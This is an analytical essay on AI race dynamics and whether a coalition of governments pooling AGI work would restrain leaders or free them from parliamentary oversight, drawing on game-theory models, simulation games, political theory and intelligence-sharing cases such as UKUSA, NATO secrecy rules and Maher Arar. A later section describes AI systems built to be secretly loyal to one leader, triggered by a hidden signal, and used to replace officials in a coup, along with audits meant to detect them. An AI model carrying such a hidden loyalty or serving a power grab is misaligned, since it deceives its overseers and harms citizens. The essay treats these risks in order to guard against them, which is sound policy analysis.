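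Tegmark's comparison with drug standards also has a weakness, because governments' incentives differ in the two cases. A country that approves unsafe drugs mostly harms its own patients, so it has good reason to stop. But a government that thinks it can control AGI might expect to dominate its rivals by ignoring the standard. His plan works if both governments believe they couldn't control AGI, but offers little otherwise.

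But a lead only answers Tegmark's objection if the leader slows down. Tegmark singled out "scaling quickly" as the fatal part of the entente, and Amodei now largely agrees. The Hugging Face attack also supports Tegmark's claim that control lags behind capability, although it doesn't show that control is impossible.

### The view from Beijing

China has objected to exclusive AI groupings for years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published by the foreign ministry in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. After Amodei's September essay, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, accused him of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper doesn't make policy, but its accusation matches the government's stated position.

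China has an interest in saying so, but the complaint about technological barriers accurately describes Amodei's plan, since he does want to deny China chips. He would let countries outside the core group join later, but only if they rejected AI-powered repression. The Communist Party already uses such methods to govern, so Beijing may see the offer more as a demand to surrender.

A coalition could make China race harder. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though he acknowledges that it didn't examine political leaders. He would start from what both sides stand to lose, as the US and the Soviet Union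 did in their arms talks.

### A small model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the problem mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does no harm. If that level is 0.3, for example, the chance of disaster is 70%.

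A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do.

Suppose the maximum capability is 1.5 and enmity is 1. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity. With five teams, that level is 1.5 ÷ 5, or 0.3. If they merge into two, it rises to 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 25%. Solving the model for teams that know more gives the other rows.

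| What each team knows | Disaster with five teams | Disaster with two teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 70% | 25% |
| Only its own capability | 75% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 75% | 52% |

Fewer teams means less danger in every row, which supports pooling. But the calculation holds enmity constant, and a coalition might increase it enough to make the race more dangerous. For example, five teams that only mildly dislike each other, with an enmity of 0.3, and have no information choose a safety level of 1.5 ÷ (5 × 0.3) = 1, which makes the AI completely safe. If they merge into two blocs with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises to 25%.

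When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This is close to Amodei's argument that democracies can use their lead to take more care. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a coalition doubles the lead to 0.4 but its chip embargo also doubles enmity to 0.8, the safety level stays at 0.5.

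The model leaves out a lot. Teams choose only once, they can't sign agreements, steal from each other or attack a rival's data centre, and merging is free. The percentages help show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but they aren't estimates of how likely a real disaster is.

### What the information result means for transparency

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities increases the danger. Teams that don't know where they stand all choose the same middling level of safety. Once they know, weak teams reduce safety to catch up, and a leader with a rival close behind has to do the same. Going from knowing only one's own capability to knowing everyone's doesn't always increase the danger. When enmity in the example is 0.5, it lowers the two-team risk from 33% to about 30%.

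The information in the model is what rivals know about each other's strength before they decide how careful to be, so this isn't an argument for keeping AI programmes secret from parliaments and the public. The model has no parliament, regulator or voters, and no one in it can inspect a team's safety work, as Amodei wants outside evaluators to do inside AI companies. If an inspector can force a team to raise its safety level, disclosure to that inspector makes the race safer.

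The result does give governments a reason not to publish exactly how far ahead or behind they are, since rivals can read whatever the public reads. A committee that meets in private could see this information without revealing it to rivals. Governments could also publish a programme's safety rules, accidents and legal basis without revealing much about its capabilities.

### What happened in 43 games

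People can lie, panic and change their minds in ways the equations don't allow for. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play the US, China and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, teams take up to two policy actions, openly or in secret, and divide their research effort between AI technologies. At the end, one or more teams may deploy "radically transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. A dice roll, adjusted for earlier safety research, determines whether it is safe.

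Players often pooled their efforts. American companies tended to side with the US government and Chinese companies with China's. Late in the game, China had often nationalised its company, while the US had formed a public-private partnership. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think nationalisation was the most effective way to solve the coordination problem, especially alongside international agreements. But in the American partnerships, the companies often kept the final decision on deployment, and they acted without their government's knowledge more often than the Chinese companies did.

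Pooling within a country didn't produce peace between the two blocs. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on the similar expectation that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator sometimes asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with significant research resources cheated.

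The games also cast doubt on two of Amodei's premises. First, leads were hard to keep. Teams constantly stole each other's models and research secrets, and several teams often reached the final technology at about the same time. Second, leading teams didn't use their leads to improve safety at the end. Some players paused development earlier, which often helped, but no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

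This is weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators designed the game, decided what happened when players tried something unexpected, and helped write the paper. They filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Most groups played in Britain or online, and many players worked in AI or were training to, so the Chinese government in these games mostly reflects Western ideas of it. Some results also follow from the rules. US players found full nationalisation harder partly because facilitators made them pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a lawsuit.

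A bigger gap for coalitions is that no team plays an ally. The designers tried adding other actors in early versions, but those without advanced AI research or the power to regulate it had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. That may be realistic, which would be bad news for smaller members of a coalition. Without allied teams, the games tested partnerships between a government and its companies, but never a treaty between the United States, Britain and Japan.

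### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines the most complete form of pooling. She finds one fairly clear benefit on racing, since a single project would have no Western competitors to beat. But regulation might achieve some of the same effect while leaving several projects in place, and competing companies can also push each other to be safer.

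She is much less sure about the race with China. A single project could move faster by combining the West's chips, or it could slow down because of bureaucracy and a lack of competition. China might speed up in either case. The West would then have replaced a race between companies with a more intense race between states, and in the mathematical model, this is the case where merging can backfire.

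The effect on security is equally uncertain. A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it might contain as many vulnerable parts as several smaller projects combined. Hadshar also thinks it could provoke larger attacks sooner, because it would be an obvious target. Governments could also help companies protect themselves without merging them. In Intelligence Rising, theft sometimes succeeded even when companies and a government had combined their cyber defences.

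A project spread across several countries would probably be even harder to secure, as Belfield also expects. Each member adds staff with access and an intelligence service that a spy could penetrate.

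## Theory: would pooling check leaders or shield them?

A prime minister who shares an AI system with eight other governments needs their agreement for some of what she wants to do. But she can also tell her parliament that the other eight insist on secrecy. Political scientists have argued about both effects since the 1990s, mostly with evidence from trade and monetary policy.

### The case for mutual restraint

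Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the source of the Intelsat plan, gives two reasons why a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. First, each country will fear that the others could leave it powerless, so it will probably demand checks and balances. Second, few democratic leaders want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want autocratic power than one leader picked at random.

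According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the board of the first AGI project would probably have the final say over what the AGI obeys. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, the board would soon control systems far more capable than anyone else's, and might be able to use them to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm other states without bloodshed. The project would then govern the world in practice, although nobody had set out to do so. A leader who controlled the board alone would be a dictator over everyone, whereas governments that shared control could oppose one of their number that became more authoritarian.

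Forethought defends leaving most countries out of a coalition with a rough count of the people represented. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million, while going from a few hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. But the count holds only if member governments still answer to their voters. If the leaders of a nine-country coalition no longer answered to their parliaments, the coalition would represent only those nine leaders.

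One of the main doubts in Forethought's note on the project is that the plan could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The note also reports growing hesitation, partly because rapid self-improvement now looks less dramatic than it did when Forethought first wrote the plan.

### How rare are would-be autocrats?

To illustrate the argument about the median leader with invented numbers, suppose each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of wanting to rule without limits, and these chances are independent. The chance that at least five of them want it is then about 0.09%, or one in 1,100, compared with one in ten for a single country's leader.

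The chances probably aren't independent, because political movements spread across borders. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an authoritarian wave in which each leader's chance of wanting unlimited power rises to 50%. The risk that most of the nine want it is then about 2.6%, nearly 30 times higher than before, though still well below 10%.

Counting leaders also makes sense only if they have equal votes. Forethought's plan gives the US a majority, so the US president would always be the median voter on ordinary decisions, and the risk on those decisions would go back to 10%.

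A larger group is also more likely to contain at least one would-be autocrat. If each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of being one, the probability that the group contains at least one is 61%. This matters little if a would-be autocrat needs the support of four other leaders, but a great deal if he can do the damage alone, for example by copying the model.

Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%. Forethought uses this gap to argue for a coalition of democracies rather than a global project. But even 31% support could be enough to bring such a leader to power.

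### What fear of domination can achieve

A country that fears domination has a reason to demand checks but may lack the power to get them. Forethought argues that the US might agree to an international project because "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens". That same control would make it harder for other members to restrain Washington. Forethought also warns that countries outside the project risk total disempowerment, so a frightened government may join on poor terms instead of demanding checks.

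Governments that fear each other will also ask for checks on each other. The Dutch government might demand a veto, a share of the keys or a seat on the board to protect itself from the Americans. It has no similar reason to demand that Dutch members of parliament can see the project's records. Governments could therefore restrain each other well without any parliament or court gaining more power over its own government.

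It works worst when several governments want to hide the same thing. In the invented case of the three allies, Belmark wants to avoid an inquiry into its strike on the road repair crew, Ardal wants to keep its listening stations secret, and Corvia doesn't want the model's error rate published. None has threatened the others, so none needs protection, and all three gain from silence. This could change if an election brought in a government that wanted to blame its predecessor, or if the dead workers were Ardal's citizens.

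A coalition also has fewer opponents outside it, as Forethought acknowledges when it compares three kinds of AGI project. If a company became too powerful, its own government could take it over. If a single country did, other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for chipmaking. A group of countries would have more military power and might control the whole chip supply chain. If its internal checks failed, there might be nobody left who could stop it.

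### How cooperation can free leaders at home

Pooling may instead shield leaders. In *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, Moravcsik (1994) argued that international cooperation usually gives governments more freedom from their own parliaments, parties and interest groups. In his model, these groups can control a government by vetoing a policy or by punishing the government later, for example at an election. To do either, they need procedures that let them act and enough information to judge what the government did. He argued that cooperation shifts four resources towards the government: initiative, institutions, information and ideas.

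Suppose Belmark's government wants to join an AI coalition. The four resources would help it in turn:

1. Ministers decide when talks start and what they cover, because only governments have seats at the table. If another country proposes a joint audit, Belmark's minister can block it there without a public vote.
2. Parliament receives a finished agreement. It can accept or reject the whole text, but changing one clause would mean reopening talks with every other government. If ministers choose a form of agreement that needs no ratification, parliament would have to pass a law to stop it, which is harder than withholding consent.
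3. Ministers know what the other governments wanted and what the technology can do, while parliament depends largely on what they choose to pass on. They can blame a partner for an unpopular clause that they proposed themselves.
4. Ministers can present a vote against the agreement as a vote against Belmark's allies. Moravcsik wrote that when the main governments in a forum such as NATO agree on a justification, domestic groups find it extremely difficult to challenge.

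Every other government in the talks gets the same advantages, so each helps the others control their critics. Moravcsik called such groups "executive cartels". In earlier theories of negotiation, leaders like being constrained at home, because telling a foreign government "my parliament would never accept that" helps them bargain. Moravcsik thought leaders cared more about domestic politics and would usually prefer looser constraints. He predicted that in extreme cases they would accept limits on their country's sovereignty and get nothing from their partners in return, because they gained freedom at home.

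His evidence came from the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. In 1974 its heads of government set up the European Council, where each leader brought one assistant. Edward Heath, a former British prime minister, recalled that the aim was to let leaders propose compromises that ministers, officials or domestic groups might otherwise block. Margaret Thatcher's government at first opposed formal majority voting on the single market but later accepted it. Majority voting meant other countries could outvote Britain, but it also gave the House of Commons less say over trade, which made protectionist demands easier to resist.

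Moravcsik treated this freedom as an added incentive to cooperate. Wolf (1999), in *The New Raison d'État as a Problem for Democracy in World Society*, went further and argued that governments may deliberately bind themselves to each other to become less dependent on their own societies. If weaker oversight is a side effect, governments might agree to fix it in an AI treaty, for example by letting their parliaments' committees share documents, but if it is part of the purpose, they will resist even easy fixes. The motive is hard to prove, though, because ministers would sign the same agreement whether they wanted better intelligence or less scrutiny.

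The theory may apply less to military AI than to civilian frontier models. Governments already control most decisions about spying and weapons, so parliaments have less power to lose to a coalition in those fields. They could lose more over civilian frontier models, which they can regulate through ordinary laws. If a coalition made those models a matter of foreign policy, ministers would gain all four advantages in a field where they now have fewer of them.

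### The reply: distance can serve democracy

Fifteen years later Moravcsik co-wrote the best-known defence of international institutions on democratic grounds, *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), with Keohane and Macedo. The paper argues that democracy involves more than direct popular control. Democracies also restrain special interests, protect minorities and individuals, and make decisions after informed debate. They often do so through bodies that voters can't control directly, such as courts and central banks. International institutions can help in the same ways, and the benefits may outweigh the loss of participation.

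This defence keeps Moravcsik's earlier finding that cooperation strengthens the executive, but counts that strength as a benefit in trade. Members of Congress may protect a few factories in their districts, while a president answers to the whole country and is more likely to consider consumers. A coalition might similarly help governments stand up to an AI company that wants weak safety rules, but it offers less help when the executive itself is the danger.

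The argument about rights applies better to that danger. Keohane and colleagues point to the European Court of Human Rights, which had issued more than 8,000 judgments since 1960 and ruled for the person bringing the case about 80% of the time. The court lets people wronged by their own government get a ruling from judges that government doesn't control. None of the four published coalition designs includes a comparable court.

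They also suggest that foreign criticism may be most valuable when a threat to national security silences critics at home. Several democracies on the UN Security Council refused to support the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and UN inspectors' reports were another warning, but the US government, media and public largely ignored both. So partners can object openly to a powerful ally without stopping it. This disagreement was also public, whereas partners in a classified AI programme might object only in private.

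Their own main counterexample is closer to what an AI coalition might do. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council, at the request of the US, required states to freeze the assets of people and institutions it linked to terrorism. A UN committee chose the names in closed session, and many states applied its decisions automatically. About 450 people and institutions in Europe lost access to their assets without the safeguards that accused people normally have. Keohane and colleagues conclude that the Council was helping to spread undemocratic norms. If a shared AI model suggested the names, people on the list would have even more trouble finding out why they were listed.

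Keohane and colleagues expect better results when well-functioning democracies make up most of the members and when independent groups take part in the debate. In two of their examples, international trade rules threatened a US law protecting dolphins and raised the price of life-saving drugs, and public protest led to changes. A military AI coalition could consist mostly of well-functioning democracies, but it would struggle to involve independent groups, because people can't protest against rules they don't know exist.

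They also find some reassurance in the weakness of international institutions, which depend on states for money and force. This is true of NATO, but an AGI project that could raise its own army would not depend on states for force.

### What the critics answered

In *Multilateralism and Democracy*, Gartzke and Naoi (2011) objected that representation defines a democracy, so it can't be traded for other benefits. They accused Keohane and colleagues of confusing good results with democratic procedures. Democracy may improve a society, and so may an international organisation, but that doesn't mean the organisation makes the society more democratic.

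They also doubted that international bodies can escape special interests, citing research showing that campaign donations from private banks influenced how members of Congress voted on funding for the International Monetary Fund. They argued that powerful states create these bodies for their own benefit and that the rules mostly constrain weaker states.

They point out that national governments usually appoint the representatives who oversee an international body, even when that body is supposed to restrain those governments. If the overseers are independent of governments instead, voters cannot remove them. A joint AI inspectorate would face the same choice. Parliaments could ease the problem by appointing some of the inspectors, but they would have to obtain this right before the treaty came into force.

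In *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics* (2011), Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik replied that they had never claimed international institutions always help democracy. They said Gartzke and Naoi had confused participation with representation, since a policy that protects a minority may represent the whole population better even if fewer people take part in making it. They agreed that special interests can capture international bodies, and called for research on when this is more likely than the capture of a democracy acting alone. They also suggested studying institutions over their whole lives, since their effects may change from one phase to the next.

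Neither side's argument settles whether pooling AI would check leaders or shield them. That depends on who belongs to a coalition, what it does and how much of its work is public. Secrecy removes several of the benefits that Keohane and colleagues describe, so their defence is weakest for intelligence and weapons.

### What AI adds

Leaders still depend on other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to issue instructions and engineers to keep the networks running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails, and a president who expects this may not try.

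Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. People who build AI could also make it secretly loyal to someone, so that it appears to serve the public until that person needs it. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to an AI that is better than any opponent at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

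The loss of parliamentary power is more serious if AI does officials' work and answers only to the minister. In Moravcsik's model, parliament can veto a policy or punish the government. Both threats depend on officials eventually obeying the law rather than a minister who ignores it. With such AI in place, parliament could win the vote without changing what the government does.

A joint project could make such a coup easier by creating a single point of control. If nine countries run their armies and ministries on the same model, someone who plants a secret loyalty in it could reach all nine at once. With nine separate models, the attacker would have to corrupt each one, and countries with untouched systems could help the others resist. A ban on frontier models outside the project would add to the danger, because nobody outside it would have a comparably strong model.

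A coalition could reduce the risk of a leader misusing a shared model by requiring, say, six governments to approve any change to whose orders it follows. But even without changing the model, a leader might misuse the copy that already runs in his own ministries. To stop him, his partners would need the power to restrict or switch off that copy. Few governments would give foreigners control over part of their own administration, and a parliament might also have good reasons to object.

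Joint audits look more promising because they make use of governments' mistrust of each other. Auditors could examine the training data and test whether the model behaves differently when an order seems to come from a particular country or person. Dutch auditors would have good reason to look for a hidden loyalty to Washington, and American auditors would have good reason to look for a loyalty to anyone else. If all the auditors were American, they might work for the same leader they needed to investigate.

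Such audits could still miss a loyalty that appears only in response to a secret signal, and auditors would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. Smaller countries might lack the experts to carry them out. Forethought's draft treaty says the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person but sets out no procedure for checking this.

A country could also build safeguards without a coalition. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes several for the US to adopt if it put AGI development under direct government control. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to refuse new training runs. Staff could raise formal objections that the project would have to resolve, and could do so through a representative to protect their identity. The project would also prepare for an internal power grab.

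A national project has the advantage that one legislature can create such a board and later strengthen it. In a coalition, several legislatures would have to agree to this, or the treaty would have to provide for it. But a president whose party controls Congress might weaken a national board, and he would have less power over auditors who work for another country.

### Predictions to test

Older alliances have raised many of the same questions without advanced AI. Their history can test these predictions:

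1. If Moravcsik is right, parliaments lose powers when their countries join, or governments choose a form of agreement that needs no vote.
2. If mutual restraint works, partner governments sometimes expose each other's abuses or refuse to take part. If governments behave like a cartel, leaks, journalists and courts reveal most abuses.
3. If governments mainly fear each other, they demand vetoes and control over their own contributions, but rarely new rights for citizens or parliaments.
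4. If one member dominates, objections from partners change the behaviour of small members more than its own.
5. If Wolf is right, ministers reject oversight even when their partners would accept it, and blame the alliance.
6. If Keohane and colleagues are right about public debate, governments correct abuses sooner in alliances that work openly than in secret ones.

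## Case histories of intelligence sharing

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of the Second World War, when the US Army and Navy each made their own arrangements with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for intercepting enemy communications. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which now intercepts communications for the US, describes this history in its *UKUSA Agreement Release*. On 5 March 1946, Britain and the US made the relationship permanent with a secret agreement, now known as UKUSA. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to Statewatch's *UK-USA*.

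The two governments agreed to exchange nearly everything, from raw intercepts to translations and code-breaking methods. Either could withhold something only if the other agreed, and both promised to keep such exceptions to a minimum. Appendices set common rules for security and distribution.

By most accounts the partners also divide much of the listening by region. Australia covers South-East Asia; New Zealand, the South Pacific; Britain, Europe and parts of Africa and the Middle East; Canada, northern Russia; and the US, most of the rest. No government has published this division, and it has probably changed. Partner agencies also used XKeyscore, an American system for searching intercepted internet traffic, according to documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

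Britain and the United States promised to tell no third party that the UKUSA agreement existed, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, acknowledged it only in 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. The text was published in June 2010, 64 years after the signing. The released papers cover only 1940 to 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), so the current terms are still secret.

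Representatives of two intelligence boards signed the agreement, and neither Congress nor Parliament voted on it. That fits Moravcsik's prediction that governments will choose forms of agreement that need no vote. But it's weak evidence that legislatures lost power, because they had almost no say over signals intelligence in 1946.

### One report, from the intercept to the minister

Originator control works through a chain of small decisions. Suppose an American station intercepts a call about a shipment of missile parts, and a report on the call reaches the British foreign secretary.

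1. An NSA analyst writes the report, leaves out how the agency got the call, and classifies it. The NSA is now the originator.
2. The analyst marks the report as releasable to Britain alone.
3. GCHQ receives it. Cleared British staff can read it, but they need the NSA's consent to give it to the French, declassify it or use it in court.
4. A British official quotes the report in an assessment of the smuggling network. The American marking carries over to that paragraph, even though a British official wrote it.
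5. The foreign secretary reads the assessment and approves an operation. She needs no further consent, because she belongs to the government that the NSA chose to inform.
6. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) asks why she approved it. At this step the government can shut the committee out. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, ministers may withhold information from a foreign government that hasn't agreed to its disclosure, if they think national security requires it.

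The minister can therefore act on a report that the committee can't use to judge her action. The NSA might well let the committee use it if she asked, but the committee can't make her ask, and it can't ask the NSA directly.

Other overseers have stronger rights of access. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), a body of appointed experts, can see anything an agency holds, including intelligence from other countries, except cabinet secrets. So a state can apply originator control to outsiders and still give its own overseers access.

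### NATO's secret rules about secrecy

NATO's security policy sets minimum standards for how members protect information. Alasdair Roberts, who taught public administration at Syracuse University, reconstructed the policy from old NATO archives and documents that governments had released. His fullest account is the law journal article *Entangling Alliances* (2003).

NATO's security policy dates from the mid-1950s and set standards for sensitive information throughout each member's government, not just for NATO's own papers. Documents could be classified as "restricted", the lowest level, without any finding that disclosure would harm NATO. Each country had to investigate the backgrounds of people who handled secrets and set up a central security authority, which NATO's security office would inspect. Nobody could lower a document's classification, or share even an unclassified paper outside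 NATO governments, without the consent of the government that wrote it.

The US took the lead in writing these rules, and several allies objected. Britain disliked American-style background checks but gave in by 1952, partly because it wanted information about nuclear weapons. Norway proposed abolishing the "restricted" category in 1955 and withdrew the idea "for the sake of unity". Denmark tried again two years later and lost. Some of these governments wanted less secrecy but accepted more to keep the alliance, and the Americans, on their side. They don't seem to have been colluding to avoid scrutiny by their parliaments.

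The rules themselves were also hard to obtain. Roberts complained in *What does NATO expect?* (2003), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Dnevnik, that NATO refused to release the policy although it wasn't classified. The alliance also told members to refuse requests for it under their freedom of information laws. NATO justified this by citing a second policy, on public disclosure, which it also withheld. When the alliance revised its security rules in 2002, the American and Canadian governments refused to release papers on the changes they had wanted.

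Some of NATO's rules on secrecy are now public. Bulgaria's information security commission has posted NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* (2012), which is binding on member nations by its own terms. NATO's disclosure policy is also public, and under it NATO releases information of permanent value once it is at least thirty years old and has passed a review. But *Secrecy of International Organizations* (Nolen, 2021) concluded that the tools citizens have for getting information from NATO still default to secrecy and don't weigh it against the public's interest in knowing.

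The policy also affected countries that wanted to join NATO. In April 1999 the alliance told candidates they would need sufficient safeguards for its most sensitive information. By late 2002, 11 of the 12 central and eastern European countries that Roberts surveyed had state-secrets laws. Ten also had right-to-information laws, so countries often introduced new rights and new restrictions together.

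Romania provides the clearest evidence of pressure. Its constitutional court had struck down an earlier secrecy bill on procedural grounds. According to a Bucharest newspaper, an intelligence colonel then told a Senate commission in April 2002 that NATO might criticise the country unless a new bill passed before 16 April. The senators approved the lower house's text.

The evidence that NATO caused this wave of laws is fairly good on timing but much weaker on content. Lithuania passed its secrets law in 1995 and Latvia in 1997, before the 1999 statement, and Roberts had no comparison group of similar countries that weren't trying to join NATO. Governments also had some room to negotiate at home. Slovakia's cabinet withdrew a proposed secrecy law in February 2001 after protests, parliament passed a law in May, and the country still joined NATO in 2004.

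Some ministers may have used the alliance as an excuse. In 2003 Bulgaria's interior minister said that proposed criminal penalties for leaks, which could have applied to journalists, were needed to meet "European standards" before the country joined NATO and the EU. Roberts pointed out that the US had no such general law, so NATO probably didn't require one. This is close to what Wolf's theory predicts, but it's hard to prove that a government is using a rule as an excuse when outsiders aren't allowed to read it.

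### Maher Arar

The best-documented case of shared intelligence harming an innocent person is that of Maher Arar, a Syrian-born Canadian. American officials detained him in September 2002 while he was changing planes in New York on his way home from Tunisia, then deported him to Syria through Jordan. Syrian interrogators tortured him and held him for about a year, and he falsely confessed to terrorist activity.

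The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police, had come across Arar while investigating someone else. They gave American agencies their entire database on the investigation without checking its reliability or attaching caveats, which are written conditions on how a recipient may use information. They had also asked for border alerts that described Arar and his wife as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda.

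In 2004 the Canadian government appointed a judge, Dennis O'Connor, to investigate. According to a Wilson Center summary, he found that the RCMP had reasonable grounds to watch Arar as part of a wider investigation, but no evidence that Arar had committed an offence or threatened Canada. JURIST's *Canada judge finds US Arar deportation ‘very likely’ prompted by false RCMP* (2006) reported his conclusion that year that inaccurate and unfair Canadian information had "very likely" led to the American decision to deport him.

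O'Connor could say only "very likely" because he couldn't see evidence from the American side. His terms of reference covered only Canadian officials, a limit Arar's lawyers discussed in their *Submissions to Commissioner O’Connor*. The US, Syria and Jordan declined to give evidence. According to the commission's press release, reprinted in SACC's *Canada Clears Maher Arar* (2006), he was satisfied that he had seen all the relevant Canadian information. The government blacked out parts of his report, so the public saw less than he did, though a court released some of the blacked-out parts in 2007.

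Other cases suggested a pattern. According to the Canadian Association of University Teachers, O'Connor found that the RCMP had sent Syrian interrogators questions to ask another Canadian, Abdullah Almalki, despite a warning that they would probably torture him.

Canada apologised to Arar in 2007 and paid him C$10.5 million. O'Connor had recommended that the RCMP never share national security information without written caveats on who may see it and how they may use it (House of Commons of Canada, *List of Recommendations Arising from Factual Inquiry*). He also proposed independent review that could follow joint investigations across agencies. Parliament did not create NSIRA, which can do this, until 2019.

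The inquiry had much less effect on the US government. It refused repeated Canadian requests to take Arar off its terrorist watch list, according to IRPP's *Arar*. This fits the prediction that scrutiny changes a small member's behaviour more than the dominant member's.

As a remedy, O'Connor wanted a form of originator control, which can be used to protect people as well as to hide mistakes. If the RCMP had followed its own policy, the Americans would have needed permission to use the material in deporting Arar, and Canadian officials would at least have had a chance to object.

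### What Britain's committee found, and who it couldn't question

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), made up of members of both houses of Parliament, examined the treatment of detainees after the attacks of September 2001. In June 2018 it published two reports, *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition: 2001–2010* and a companion on current issues. Rendition means moving a prisoner to another country outside the normal legal process.

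British agencies had shared questions and intelligence, mainly with the US. The committee found 232 cases in which they continued sharing after they knew or suspected that a partner was mistreating a detainee. In another 198 cases, they received intelligence from detainees whose mistreatment they knew of or should have suspected. British staff reported seeing mistreatment 13 times. The agencies also suggested, planned or agreed to 28 rendition operations and offered to help pay for three. The committee found no "smoking gun" to show that the agencies had a policy of deliberately ignoring American abuses.

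The committee read about 40,000 documents, but the government refused to let it question officers who had been involved at the time. The committee decided it couldn't produce a credible full account on those terms and ended the inquiry early. The main obstacle was the government's decision about its own staff. A country with no allies could have blocked the inquiry in the same way, so intelligence sharing isn't to blame for everything the committee didn't learn.

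In 2020 the government replaced its guidance on detainees with stricter principles, which also cover counter-terrorism police and the National Crime Agency. It had asked the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees surveillance and other covert powers, to propose changes. IPCO said in its *Annual Report 2018* that a transparency challenge by the charity Reprieve had informed its thinking. But in 2019 ministers rejected calls for an inquiry led by a judge, who might have questioned the missing witnesses.

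No partner government exposed the abuses in either case. Arar's family campaigned for him in public, and he told his story when he came home. In Britain, former detainees, journalists and lawyers did the most to expose the abuses, helped by Libyan intelligence files found when Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011. This supports the idea that allies often protect each other from embarrassment, though governments could have objected privately.

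### When partners set conditions

In 1998 Britain's foreign intelligence service thought it might be able to help the CIA capture Osama bin Laden. Ministers agreed on condition that the Americans promised to treat him humanely, according to *Rendition*, a 2007 report by Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee. The operation didn't happen.

The same report shows how a condition can fail. In 2002 MI5, the domestic security service, told the Americans about Bisher al-Rawi and Jamil el-Banna, two British residents travelling to Gambia, with a caveat that nobody should act on the information. The US took both men to Afghanistan and then to Guantánamo Bay. MI5 hadn't expected this, because the Americans had respected such caveats for about 20 years, but nothing could enforce them once Washington decided that something else mattered more.

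A supplier has more control over information it hasn't sent yet. Canada's signals intelligence agency found it was passing data about communications to its Five Eyes partners without properly removing details that could identify Canadians. It suspended this sharing in 2014, and the defence minister said in 2016 that it wouldn't resume until he was satisfied with the protections. However, the law protected Canadians, so the case is weak evidence of whether partners will defend each other's citizens.

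Edward Snowden's 2013 leak is the best evidence that scrutiny of one country's intelligence agencies can spread to those of its allies. The documents he gave journalists exposed foreign agencies as well as the NSA. Germany's parliament opened an inquiry in 2014 into the NSA and German cooperation with it, and passed a new law on foreign surveillance in 2016. *Legality in case of international intelligence cooperation*, part of a 2017 study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes the new conditions. The German service and its partner must set out the aims, scope, duration and safeguards of certain kinds of cooperation in writing, and the chancellor's office must approve the document before work begins. The service must also consult the data protection authority before it creates a database to share with foreign partners.

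Britain rewrote its surveillance law in 2016 as well, after several reviews and some pressure from the courts. Both reforms were mixed for oversight, since they also gave a firmer legal basis to things the agencies were already doing. But without the leaks, neither parliament would probably have acted when it did. An alliance gives a whistleblower in one country access to secrets about several governments, so one leak can start debates in all of them, but the alliance doesn't give any parliament a regular way to get the same information.

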